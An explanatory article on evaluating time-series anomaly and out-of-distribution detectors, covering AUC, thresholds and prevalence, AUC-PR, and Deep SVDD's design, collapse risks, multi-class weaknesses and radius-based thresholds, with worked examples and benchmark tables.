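# Time-series anomaly detectors and the limits of AUC: how well Deep SVDD, Anomaly Transformer and others separate familiar from held-out data

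## What a detector outputs and what AUC measures

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the vibration of a pump or the voltage of a heartbeat. Anomaly detection means finding the parts that do not fit the rest. Many recent detectors are neural networks trained on data assumed to be normal, because faults are rare and labelled faults are rarer. Two of the best known are Deep SVDD and Anomaly Transformer. Deep SVDD learns to map normal data close to a fixed centre and scores new data by their distance from it. Anomaly Transformer combines a reconstruction error with a measure computed from the network's attention weights.

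Such a network outputs a number, the anomaly score, for each time point, window or whole series. A higher score means less familiar data. Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Researchers mostly compare detectors without choosing a threshold, by reporting AUC, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC in some papers). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. At a threshold that flags only 1% of normal data, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss half of all anomalies while two in three of its alarms are false, so an AUC of 0.95 does not mean the detector is right 95% of the time.

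### From a stream to scores

A network of this kind takes inputs of fixed length, so it processes a long stream one window at a time. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia, 2026) gives the full procedure for detectors that work by reconstruction. Such a network learns to reproduce windows of normal data, on the assumption that it will then reproduce familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The user fixes a window length w and moves the window along the stream in steps of length s, the stride. Within each window, the error at a time point is the squared difference between the real and reconstructed values. A time point that lies in several windows has several errors, and its anomaly score is their mean.

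For a stream of 960 readings and a window of 96, a stride of 96 gives ten windows that do not overlap, and each reading gets one error. A stride of 1 gives 865 windows, and a reading in the middle of the stream gets 96 errors, each computed with different surrounding readings. Averaging those errors makes the score depend less on where the reading falls in a window, but a stride of 1 requires about 86 times as many passes through the network.

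Whether windows overlap can change how architectures rank, and papers often leave this setting unspecified. Coulaud and colleagues ran seven reconstruction models on 350 single-variable series from TSB-AD, a curated benchmark. Going from disjoint to overlapping windows raised the average AUC of a plain autoencoder from 0.78 to 0.86. A Transformer rose only from 0.74 to 0.76 and dropped from second place to a tie for fourth. The study was offline, as the researchers normalised each series with its overall mean and standard deviation, which include data that a live detector would not yet have received.

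Other detectors forecast the next values and use the forecast error as the score, or measure how far a window lies from those in the training data. They often convert window scores to time-point scores in the same way. *HCFM* (2026), which proposes a detector based on flow matching (a technique from generative modelling), also averages the scores of the overlapping windows that contain each time point.

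### Two tasks with the same tools

In the classic task, the anomaly is a stretch within one stream, and the detector scores each time point. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a survey of evaluation measures, describes such an anomaly as a point or a run of neighbouring points with unexpected values. A value can be unexpected only because of when it occurs, such as a normal noon temperature recorded at midnight. Human labellers mark every time point as normal or anomalous, although there is rarely a definite answer to what counts as an anomaly or where one begins and ends.

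The other task is to recognise whole series of a kind the network was not trained on. Data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) takes 13 datasets from a public archive and splits each by class. If a dataset has six classes, the network trains on three and the other three appear only in the test, which contains equal numbers of ID and OOD series. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) holds out entire datasets instead, so the OOD series can come from a different sensor.

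Both tasks use a score and a threshold, and papers on both report AUC. But half of the items in the *TS-OOD* tests are OOD, while anomalous points in a stream are usually rare, and this difference strongly affects how far an alarm can be trusted. Points in a stream are also ordered in time, but, as *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), another detector paper, points out, AUC treats each point separately and makes no allowance for a detection that comes a few steps early or late. Because every point counts equally, a single anomaly of 500 points counts as much towards a stream's AUC as a hundred anomalies of five points each. Researchers who work on streams have devised corrections, including point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole anomalous segment if it flags any point in it, and VUS-PR, which allows a tolerance around the labelled edges.

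### What a threshold does

Nine series are enough to show all the basic measures. Five are ID, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four are OOD, with scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. OOD is the positive class, so an OOD series above the threshold is a true positive (TP) and one below it is a false negative (FN). An ID series above the threshold is a false positive (FP), and one below it is a true negative (TN).

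| Measure | Formula | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/3 = 1 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |

TPR is the share of OOD items that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of ID items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it does not count true negatives, the normal items that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a detector with 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.9 whether it has no true negatives or 10,000.

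All four numbers depend on the threshold, so a paper that reports them has to choose a threshold. Lunardi and colleagues note that the usual choice in OOD detection is the threshold at which the detector accepts a fixed share of ID samples, such as 95%. Some work on streams uses the mean of the scores plus a few standard deviations. Many papers, including *HCFM*, report the best F1 over all possible thresholds, which would be 0.89 for the nine series. Finding this oracle threshold requires the test labels, so no deployed system has it. Sørbø and Ruocco treat the resulting score as an upper limit.

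FPR at 95% TPR, a fixed-recall measure, is also common. It is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. With only four OOD series, the detector has to catch them all to reach 95%, so the value here is 0.2. The number is comparable across papers only if they treat the same class as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat OOD samples as positive, others treat ID samples as positive, and some do not specify. If ID samples are positive, the measure is the share of OOD samples that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID samples.

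### AUC as a count of pairs

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. For the nine series, the curve rises vertically to a TPR of 0.75 as the threshold passes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At 0.6 the threshold passes an ID series, and the curve moves right to an FPR of 0.2. At 0.5 TPR rises to 1, and it stays there as FPR rises to 1. The area under the curve is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.95.

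The same number comes from counting pairs. Five ID series and four OOD series make 20 pairs. The OOD series with scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 rank above all five ID series, which gives 15 pairs in the right order. The one with score 0.5 ranks above four of them and below the one at 0.6. That makes 19 of 20, or 0.95. In general,

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The two calculations agree because each ID item contributes one column to the area. The column's width is one over the number of ID items, and its height is the share of OOD items that score above that item. The columns therefore add up to the share of ID-OOD pairs that are correctly ordered. A detector whose scores carry no information about which items are anomalous has an expected AUC of 0.5.

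AUC depends only on the order of the scores, including ties. Any change that preserves this order, such as taking the logarithm of positive scores or multiplying all scores by 1,000, leaves AUC unchanged. The ROC curve also stays the same, as do the FPR at 95% TPR and the best F1.

Rescaling the scores can make a threshold fixed in advance fail, even when AUC doesn't change. Raising each of the nine scores to the tenth power turns 0.9 into about 0.35 and 0.5 into about 0.001. AUC is still 0.95, but the threshold of 0.45, which used to catch every OOD series, now produces no alarms. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on an AI system for reading medical scans, describes a similar failure in practice. At the default threshold of 0.5, a model gave no positive result for 11 of its 14 labels across 12,000 test studies, though one of those 11 labels had an AUC of 0.830. The paper's remedy is to choose a threshold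 for each label on separate validation data. This is sensible in radiology but much harder for anomaly detectors, whose users may have no labelled anomalies.

Rescaling can also change what a score means without changing any decision. Baygin and colleagues took the predicted probabilities for 5,000 cases and multiplied their log-odds by 0.5, 1 and 2. All three versions had an AUC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769 at a threshold of 0.5. But only the unscaled probabilities matched how often the event occurred. Halving the log-odds made the model underconfident, and doubling them made it overconfident.

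When a benchmark computes AUC separately for each series and then averages the results, the average also doesn't reflect differences in score scale between series. Normal scores could be near 1 for one pump and near 50 for the next without lowering the average AUC, but an operator would then have trouble setting one threshold for all the pumps.

### An AUC of 0.95 at three thresholds

Nine series cannot show what happens at an FPR of 1%, so suppose a large population. ID scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, OOD scores follow one with mean 2.326, and both have standard deviation 1. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then also normal, with mean 2.326 and standard deviation √2. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

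AUC = Φ(2.326 / √2) = Φ(1.645) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

This detector is strong by the standards of the field, but it still needs a threshold. Prevalence, in the last two columns, is the share of OOD items in the data.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1% | 50% | 98% | 34% |
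| 1.645 | 5% | 75% | 94% | 13% |
| 0.681 | 25% | 95% | 79% | 4% |

A threshold of 2.326 limits false positives to 1% of ID items. This is also the mean of the OOD scores, so the detector misses the half of OOD items that score below it. Catching 95% of OOD items requires lowering the threshold to 0.681, but about a quarter of ID items score above that. The middle row shows the usual setting in OOD detection, which accepts 95% of ID samples.

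This is consistent with an AUC of 0.95, which means that a random OOD item outscores a random ID item 95% of the time. To keep false alarms rare, though, a threshold has to be above nearly all the ID scores, including the highest 1%, and those are the ones that overlap with the OOD scores.

The precision columns depend on something that is no property of the detector at all. Precision can be written in terms of prevalence π:

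precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With the threshold at 2.326 and 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, the detector catches 50 of the 100 OOD items and flags 99 of the 9,900 ID items, so 50 of its 149 alarms are correct, about one in three. In a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD items, like those of Gungor and colleagues, 98% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold. The number of false alarms can also be a nuisance. At a 1% FPR, a sensor with one reading a minute would produce about 14 on an ordinary day, though in a real stream they would tend to come in runs.

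The effect grows as anomalies get rarer. Baygin and colleagues held TPR at 0.8 and FPR at 0.1 and lowered the prevalence of anomalies from 50% to 0.1%. Precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008, and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016. AUC stays the same because it is calculated from TPR and FPR, each of which is calculated within one class and so doesn't depend on the class mix.

### AUC-PR and the dispute over rare anomalies

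One response is to report AUC-PR instead, the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is usually calculated as average precision, which goes down the ranking from the top and, each time recall rises, adds the precision at that point multiplied by the rise. For the nine series, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.75 and 4/5 at the last OOD series, so the sum is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. This equals the AUC only by coincidence. If we replace each ID series with 99 copies of itself, AUC is still 0.95, but the last OOD series now ranks below 99 false alarms, and average precision drops to 0.76.

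Baygin and colleagues did the same with 100 positive and 100 negative scores and an AUC of 0.866. Copying the negatives 99 times reduced average precision from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking has an expected average precision close to the prevalence, here 0.011, so 0.354 is still about thirty times better than chance. An AUC-PR is nearly impossible to interpret without the prevalence, and values from an evenly split OOD test and from a stream with 1% anomalies should not be compared directly.

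Two detectors can also rank differently under AUC and AUC-PR. Sørbø and Ruocco constructed two detectors, blue and green, for data with 2% anomalies. Green has the higher TPR at most false-positive rates and so the higher AUC. Blue has a much higher AUC-PR. It also has the higher TPR at low false-positive rates, so it is the better choice when few false alarms are acceptable.

Examples like this are behind the common advice to prefer AUC-PR when anomalies are rare. *No Scale Left Behind* repeats this advice, arguing that AUC can look optimistic when the false-positive rate is calculated over a huge number of normal points. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, analyse how each measure responds to a model's mistakes and conclude that AUC-PR is not generally superior under class imbalance. They add that AUC-PR can do harm by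 unduly favouring improvements in subpopulations where positives are more frequent.

The choice of measure depends on which part of the ranking the user will act on, not only on how rare anomalies are. An operator who has time for only a handful of alarms a day uses the very top of the ranking, where AUC-PR is the more sensitive measure. Someone who must not miss a fault and can tolerate many false alarms uses the ranking much further down, where AUC-PR gives little weight to differences. In both cases, the area under the curve does not show how many alarms will be false at the threshold in use.

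### What AUC is good for, and the best possible score

AUC works well for comparing rankings when nobody has chosen a threshold. Gungor and colleagues picked it, along with AUC-PR, because neither metric needs one. AUC also allows comparison between scores that have no common unit, such as a squared error, a distance and a quantity computed from attention weights.

Other measures are more informative than AUC once an operating point has been chosen, or once the relative harm of misses and false alarms is even roughly known. Baygin and colleagues applied five rules for choosing a threshold to a single set of scores, at 10% prevalence, so all five had the same AUC. The rule that maximised F1 on validation data caught 78% of positives in the test, with a precision of 0.70. The rule that required 95% recall caught 95%, with a precision of 0.35. If a miss is counted as 20 false alarms, the F1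 rule did worst of the five, with the equivalent of 473.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases against 274 for the recall rule.

The best possible score for separating ID from OOD data is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), where p_id(x) and p_ood(x) are the probability densities of ID and OOD data at the input x. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out this result, which follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Thresholding this ratio gives the highest true-positive rate that any score can reach at each false-positive rate, so it also gives the highest possible AUC and the lowest possible FPR at 95% TPR.

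In the example with two normal distributions, the likelihood ratio at a score s is exp(2.326s − 2.705). This rises with s, so ranking by s is the same as ranking by the ratio, and the overlap between the distributions prevents any further processing of those scores from catching more than 50% of OOD items at a 1% FPR. At the threshold of 2.326 the ratio is about 15, which means that this score is about 15 times as likely for an OOD item as for an ID item. But at 1% prevalence there are 99 ID items for every OOD item, so an item right at the threshold has only about a 13% probability of being OOD. An operator who wanted alarms only for items more likely OOD than not would have to raise the threshold to about 3.14, and would catch about 21% of the OOD items.

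In practice, neither density is known, and a detector trained only on normal data has no sample from p_ood. At best, it can estimate p_id and give higher anomaly scores to inputs with lower density. This produces the same ranking as the likelihood ratio if p_ood is uniform, but faults are generally not distributed uniformly. For example, if normal readings are independent Gaussian noise around a constant level, the window with the highest density under p_id is a flat line at that level. A sensor stuck at its average reading produces the same line, so a detector with a perfect estimate of p_id would give this fault the lowest anomaly score.

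## Deep SVDD and distance from a learned centre

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) scores an input by its distance from a fixed centre, without estimating a density. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced it in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), a paper on images.

Deep SVDD is named after SVDD, a method Tax and Duin published in 2004. SVDD applies a fixed transformation to the data and then finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training items. The computation this requires grows at least with the square of the number of items. Deep SVDD replaces the fixed transformation with a trained network, so the computation grows only linearly with that number. The detector consists of the network's weights, the sphere's centre and sometimes its radius.

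### The network, the centre and the two objectives

The network φ, with weights W, maps an input x to a point φ(x; W) in the output space. Ruff and colleagues used an output space of 32 or 128 dimensions. They took the starting weights from an autoencoder trained on the same normal data, then passed training data through the network once and set the centre c to the mean of the outputs. After that, c stays fixed and training changes only the weights.

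The simpler version of the method minimises the one-class objective:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the mean squared distance from the centre over the n training items. The second is weight decay, a small penalty on large weights in each layer l. To bring all the training items close to one point, the network has to respond mainly to what they have in common. An input that lacks these common features should be mapped further from the centre, but the objective doesn't guarantee this because it contains no anomalies.

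The soft-boundary objective adds a sphere of radius R around c and a parameter ν (nu) between 0 and 1:

R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

A larger sphere increases the R² term of the loss, while a smaller one leaves more training items outside and adds a penalty for each. The sum of these penalties is divided by νn, so ν controls how much they count. With 1,000 training items and ν = 0.1, νn is 100. If 150 items are outside, a small increase in R² reduces the penalty term by 1.5 times that increase, so a larger sphere is better. If only 60 are outside, the reduction is 0.6 times the increase, so a smaller sphere is better. The two terms balance when about 100 items are outside, so R is the distance from the centre within which 90% of the training items fall. In training, Ruff and colleagues updated the network's weights for five passes through the data with R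 fixed, recomputed R from the new distances, and repeated the process.

"Deep One-Class Classification" proves that, at the best radius R, at most a fraction ν of the training items are outside the sphere, and at least a fraction ν are outside or exactly on it. This ν-property is meant to let users specify how many anomalies they suspect in their training data. The proof treats the network's outputs as given and covers only the training items.

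Both versions give a new input the same kind of anomaly score, its squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

With the soft boundary, a user can subtract R² from each score so that inputs outside the sphere score above zero. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC of a trained model doesn't measure whether R is a good threshold.

### Collapse and the rules against it

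Both objectives have a perfect but useless solution, known as hypersphere collapse. If the network outputs c for every input, all distances are zero and R shrinks to zero. Every test item then has the same score, so every pair is a tie and AUC is 0.5.

Ruff and colleagues showed how a Deep SVDD network can end up mapping every input to the centre, and derived design rules from this. If training could move the centre, it could set all the network's weights to zero, which makes the output constant, and move the centre to that output. The centre therefore has to stay fixed at a point other than the all-zero network's output.

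The network must also have no biases. A bias is a constant that a layer adds whatever the input, so a layer with zero weights and a suitable bias can produce c every time. Activation functions that level off at a non-zero value, such as the sigmoid, can have the same effect as a bias. If some feature is positive for all inputs, a large enough weight on it pushes the unit to its upper limit for every input, and the unit then acts as a constant. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend unbounded functions, or functions whose only bound is zero, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

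Without biases, a network made only of linear or convolutional layers and ReLUs maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output, and doubling the input doubles the output. If the user normalises a sensor's readings to an average of zero, a sensor stuck at its average produces an all-zero window, which scores ‖c‖². A network with all weights at zero would give every training window that same score, so if training has improved on this network at all, the stuck sensor scores above the training average. A perfect density estimate would give the same fault the lowest possible anomaly score. A normal pattern at twice its usual amplitude lands near 2c and also scores about ‖c‖², even if the user does not care about amplitude.

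The rules prevent exact collapse by these routes, but a flexible network can still map nearly all its inputs to a tiny region and lose most of the useful differences between them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls protection against collapse a recurring question for this family of methods. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among Deep SVDD's deficiencies.

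### The original image tests

Ruff and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which each have ten classes. They used a one-versus-rest design, in which each experiment treated one class as normal and trained the network only on that class. The test set of 10,000 images contained all ten classes.

On MNIST, the one-class version had an average AUC of 0.948 over the ten digits, from 0.885 for the digit 5 to 0.997 for the digit 1. The older SVDD averaged 0.913. On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 0.648, and with birds as the normal class Deep SVDD was barely better than chance, at 0.508. The soft-boundary version did slightly worse on both datasets, with averages of 0.935 and 0.633. Ruff and colleagues suggest this may be because their training data contained no anomalies. They tried ν at 0.01 and 0.1 and reported the better result,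 so they were using ν to tune the ranking. These tests did not measure how many normal images fell outside R.

### From images to time series

Deep SVDD's objectives don't restrict the type of input, so the simplest way to use it on a time series is to cut the series into windows and replace the image network with a sequence encoder, which maps each window to a single point. DeepOD, a Python library of deep anomaly detectors, includes such a version. By default, its encoder is a Transformer that maps each window of 30 time steps to a point with 64 coordinates, and successive training windows start 10 steps apart.

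Xu, in *Source code for deepod.models.time_series.dsvdd*, implements only the one-class objective, without R or ν. The centre, c, is the untrained network's mean output over all the training windows. If a coordinate of c is closer to zero than 0.1, the code moves it to 0.1 or −0.1, because zero weights could easily match a coordinate near zero. DeepOD also offers two recurrent encoders, GRU and LSTM, which depart from the original design rules by having a bias in their final layer. The network could collapse completely if that layer had zero weights and a bias equal to c.

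In Xu's *Source code for deepod.core.base_model*, the window moves one step at a time, and each window's score is assigned to its last time point. No complete 30-reading window ends at any of the first 29 readings, so they get a score of zero. This method suits live monitoring because no score depends on later readings. However, a one-reading spike is in 30 windows, so it can raise the score at that reading and at the next 29. If the labels mark only the spike, high scores at the other 29 readings lower the AUC, although an operator would probably regard all 30 as one correct alarm.

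Shen, Li and Kwok presented a more elaborate adaptation, the temporal hierarchical one-class network (THOC), in *Timeseries Anomaly Detection using Temporal Hierarchical One-Class Network* (2020). They argue that running a one-class detector over sliding windows does not capture the dependence between time steps well enough. THOC reads the stream with a dilated recurrent network, in which each layer connects each time step to an earlier state, at a distance that differs between layers. In a three-layer example, the distances are one, two and four steps, so lower layers carry short-term information and upper layers carry longer-term information.

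Each of these time scales has several centres. At the shortest scale, THOC compares the current features with every centre by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It then divides the features among the centres in proportion to a softmax of the similarities, so the most similar centre gets the largest share. THOC combines the resulting mixtures with the features from the next time scale and repeats the procedure, so the top layer includes information from every scale. The anomaly score is the weighted average of the cosine distances between the mixtures and their centres at that layer.

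Unlike Deep SVDD, THOC trains its centres. One extra loss pushes the centres within each layer towards orthogonality to keep them from merging. Another trains each layer to predict future values of the series from its current state.

### Five time-series datasets, with one normal class and with many

In *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images*, Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues (2021) compared Deep SVDD with nine other detectors and with their own, NeuTraL AD. They tested how well each detector recognised whole series from an unfamiliar class, using five datasets from a public archive. They chose these datasets because classifiers trained with labels separate their classes well.

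| Dataset | What each series records | Classes | Channels | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic Digits (SAD) | Sound of one digit, from 88 speakers | 10 | 13 | 50 |
| NATOPS | Body movements used to direct naval aircraft | 6 | 24 | 51 |
| Character Trajectories (CT) | Pen velocity while writing one character | 20 | 3 | 182 |
| Epilepsy (EPSY) | Walking, running, sawing or a mimicked seizure | 4 | 3 | 203 |
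| Racket Sports (RS) | Smartwatch motion during a badminton or squash stroke | 4 | 6 | 30 |

NeuTraL AD learns a set of transformations, 12 in these tests, instead of a centre. Each transformation produces a different view of a series, and the encoder learns to place each view close to the original series and far from the other views. The loss for this task is also the anomaly score, on the assumption that the network will do the task well for familiar series and badly for unfamiliar ones.

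The one-versus-rest tests treated one class as normal and the others as anomalous, while the n-versus-rest tests treated n classes as normal. For the results below, n was one less than the number of classes, so on the digits dataset a detector trained on nine digits and had to recognise the tenth as new. Each cell gives the one-versus-rest AUC followed by the n-versus-rest AUC, and the last column gives the unweighted average over the datasets.

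| Detector and basis of its score | SAD | NATOPS | CT | EPSY | RS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (distance from one centre) | 0.860 / 0.597 | 0.886 / 0.592 | 0.957 / 0.544 | 0.576 / 0.529 | 0.774 / 0.622 | 0.811 / 0.577 |
| One-class SVM (kernel boundary) | 0.953 / 0.602 | 0.860 / 0.576 | 0.974 / 0.578 | 0.611 / 0.502 | 0.700 / 0.559 | 0.820 / 0.563 |
| Isolation forest (random trees) | 0.882 / 0.569 | 0.854 / 0.560 | 0.943 / 0.579 | 0.677 / 0.553 | 0.693 / 0.584 | 0.810 / 0.569 |
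| LOF (nearest neighbours) | 0.983 / 0.931 | 0.892 / 0.712 | 0.978 / 0.903 | 0.561 / 0.547 | 0.574 / 0.594 | 0.798 / 0.737 |
| RNN (likelihood of next values) | 0.815 / 0.530 | 0.895 / 0.656 | 0.963 / 0.557 | 0.804 / 0.749 | 0.847 / 0.758 | 0.865 / 0.650 |
| LSTM-ED (reconstruction error) | 0.931 / 0.589 | 0.915 / 0.569 | 0.790 / 0.509 | 0.826 / 0.568 | 0.654 / 0.631 | 0.823 / 0.573 |
| DAGMM (density in an autoencoder) | 0.809 / 0.493 | 0.789 / 0.532 | 0.898 / 0.475 | 0.722 / 0.520 | 0.510 / 0.478 | 0.746 / 0.500 |
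| GOAD (random transformations) | 0.947 / 0.705 | 0.871 / 0.615 | 0.977 / 0.811 | 0.767 / 0.627 | 0.799 / 0.682 | 0.872 / 0.688 |
| DROCC (artificial outliers) | 0.858 / 0.588 | 0.872 / 0.607 | 0.953 / 0.576 | 0.858 / 0.555 | 0.800 / 0.609 | 0.868 / 0.587 |
| Hand-made transformations | 0.967 / 0.748 | 0.784 / 0.708 | 0.979 / 0.630 | 0.804 / 0.698 | 0.877 / 0.816 | 0.882 / 0.720 |
| NeuTraL AD (learned transformations) | 0.989 / 0.851 | 0.945 / 0.748 | 0.993 / 0.874 | 0.926 / 0.805 | 0.865 / 0.800 | 0.944 / 0.816 |

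With a single normal class, Deep SVDD ranked series well on three datasets and poorly on Epilepsy, where its AUC was 0.576. With several normal classes, its AUC was close to chance on every dataset, falling from 0.957 to 0.544 on Character Trajectories.

Deep SVDD used the same encoder architecture as NeuTraL AD, so a stronger encoder can't explain the difference between them. But NeuTraL AD had a tuning advantage because Qiu and colleagues used 10% of the test set to choose the form of its transformations. They also report the best-performing settings for DAGMM and GOAD.

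Any detector should lose some AUC when more classes count as normal. With one normal digit, the anomalies are nine other digits, and most of them may sound quite different from it. With nine normal digits, the tenth has to stand out from all of them, including the one it most resembles. LOF (local outlier factor), a method from 2000, compares how densely the data lie around an item with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours. It lost only 0.052 on the digits and 0.075 on Character Trajectories, where Deep SVDD lost 0.263 and 0.413. This suggests that much of Deep SVDD's fall was avoidable, because the held-out classes were still distinguishable from the normal ones on these two datasets. LOF performed poorly on Epilepsy and Racket Sports in both designs, so it isn't a general solution.

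Qiu and colleagues also raised the number of normal classes, from one to nine on the digits and from one to five on NATOPS. The AUC of every method fell as they added classes. Once more than three digits were normal, LOF outperformed all the deep detectors.

### Why one centre fits several classes badly

Deep SVDD's objective penalises any difference between normal items. When the normal data are recordings of nine different digits, the network lowers its loss by discarding the acoustic features that distinguish those digits from one another. But the same features may also distinguish the tenth digit from the other nine. If the network discards them, it maps the tenth digit near the centre too.

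If the network does not map all the normal classes close to the centre, they form separate clusters, and distance from the centre becomes misleading. Suppose that a network has two outputs, with its centre c at (0, 0) and two normal classes around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). A typical normal series has a squared distance of about 9. A sphere large enough to hold both clusters also encloses the empty space between them, so an unfamiliar series that lands there, at (0, 1), has a squared distance of 1 and ranks as more familiar than nearly all normal data. This arrangement is natural because c is the mean of the initial outputs, so it starts between the classes.

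*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* notes that Deep SVDD can be seen as clustering with a single prototype. Later papers have tried to improve on the single sphere. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) plots a case in which the sphere fits even the training data badly, and a smaller radius would leave many normal points outside. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives each normal class its own sphere with a learned radius, and accepts an input that falls inside any of them. This method requires class labels for the normal data, which an operator of a pump or a power plant may not have.

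THOC uses several centres without class labels, and Shen and colleagues tested how much they help on a dataset of hand positions from a video. A detector using features from the top of the recurrent network reached an F1 of 0.447 with one centre and 0.517 with several. The full hierarchy reached 0.569 with one centre per layer and 0.633 with several. Standard Deep SVDD on sliding windows reached 0.373.

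However, the extra centres were not enough by themselves. Without the losses for prediction and for keeping the centres apart, the full THOC network had an F1 of only 0.336. A reviewer noted in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020) that the distance loss alone did worse than most of the competing methods. Shen and colleagues explain that centres may become similar or even identical if nothing keeps them apart. All these figures come from one small dataset, and each is an F1 at a single threshold, so they can't be compared with the AUCs of Qiu and colleagues.

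### Why R is a weak threshold

The soft-boundary version has a radius that can serve as a threshold, and its parameter ν controls the fraction of training items that fall outside it. If ν is 0.05, the false-alarm rate on new normal data will usually be above 5%. Training reduces the training items' distances from the centre, and the network can do this partly by fitting accidental details, such as the noise in particular windows. New normal windows have different noise, so they tend to land further out, just as a model's error is usually higher on new data than on its training data. How far the false-alarm rate exceeds ν depends on the amount of training data and the flexibility of the network.

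In this invented example, a network has two outputs, and each group of windows forms a round Gaussian cloud around the centre. Squared distances within each group therefore follow an exponential distribution, and the share of a group beyond R² is exp(−R² / mean squared distance). The mean squared distance is 1 for training windows, 2 for unseen normal windows and 38 for anomalous windows. With ν = 0.05, the training mean gives an R² of 3.0.

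| Group (invented numbers) | Mean squared distance | Share beyond R² = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training windows | 1 | 5% |
| Unseen normal windows | 2 | 22% |
| Anomalous windows | 38 | 92% |

The AUC for separating anomalous from unseen normal windows is 38 / (38 + 2) = 0.95, yet the false-alarm rate is more than four times ν. Among 10,000 windows with 1% anomalies, the user would expect 495 false alarms but get about 2,200, along with 92 correct alarms. With the same ranking, a threshold of 6.0 would lower the false-alarm rate to the intended 5% and still catch 85% of the anomalies. To find that threshold, the user needs the distances of normal windows that the network has not trained on.

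More outputs can make the problem worse, because squared distances vary less relative to their mean, so a small increase in the mean pushes many windows past the boundary. In the two-output example, if the mean were 20% higher for unseen normal windows than for training windows, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 8%. With 64 independent outputs of equal spread, the same increase would raise it to about 29%. The outputs of a real network are usually correlated, so the effect would be smaller.

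A version of Deep SVDD without R has the same problem if its threshold also comes from training scores. DeepOD has no R, but by default it sets its alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores, which serves the same purpose as R with ν = 0.1.

A boundary that leaves out a tenth of normal data is a poor definition of an anomaly, even when there is no gap between training and unseen data. Belov, Kolotkov and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own detector in *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares*. They trained a soft-boundary Deep SVDD with ν = 0.1 on simulated brightness curves of ordinary flares, adding fresh noise at every pass, which gives the network less chance to memorise particular noise. They fit a smooth curve to the distances of normal flares beyond the radius R and use it to estimate how unusual a new flare's distance would be for a normal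 one, rather than treating every flare outside R as anomalous.

Their index classified 36% of real white-light flares from the Kepler space telescope as weak anomalies and 30% as strong ones. Belov and colleagues take this as a sign that many flares depart from the standard picture. Some of these high scores could also come from differences between real and simulated data, since any such difference can move ordinary flares farther from the centre. Distance alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

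*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* also criticises Deep SVDD for estimating the centre c and radius R heuristically instead of training them as network parameters, because the final sphere can then be clearly different from the best one. The paper proposes building both into the network's last layer. This may give a better sphere, but a radius fitted to training distances can still be too small for new data.

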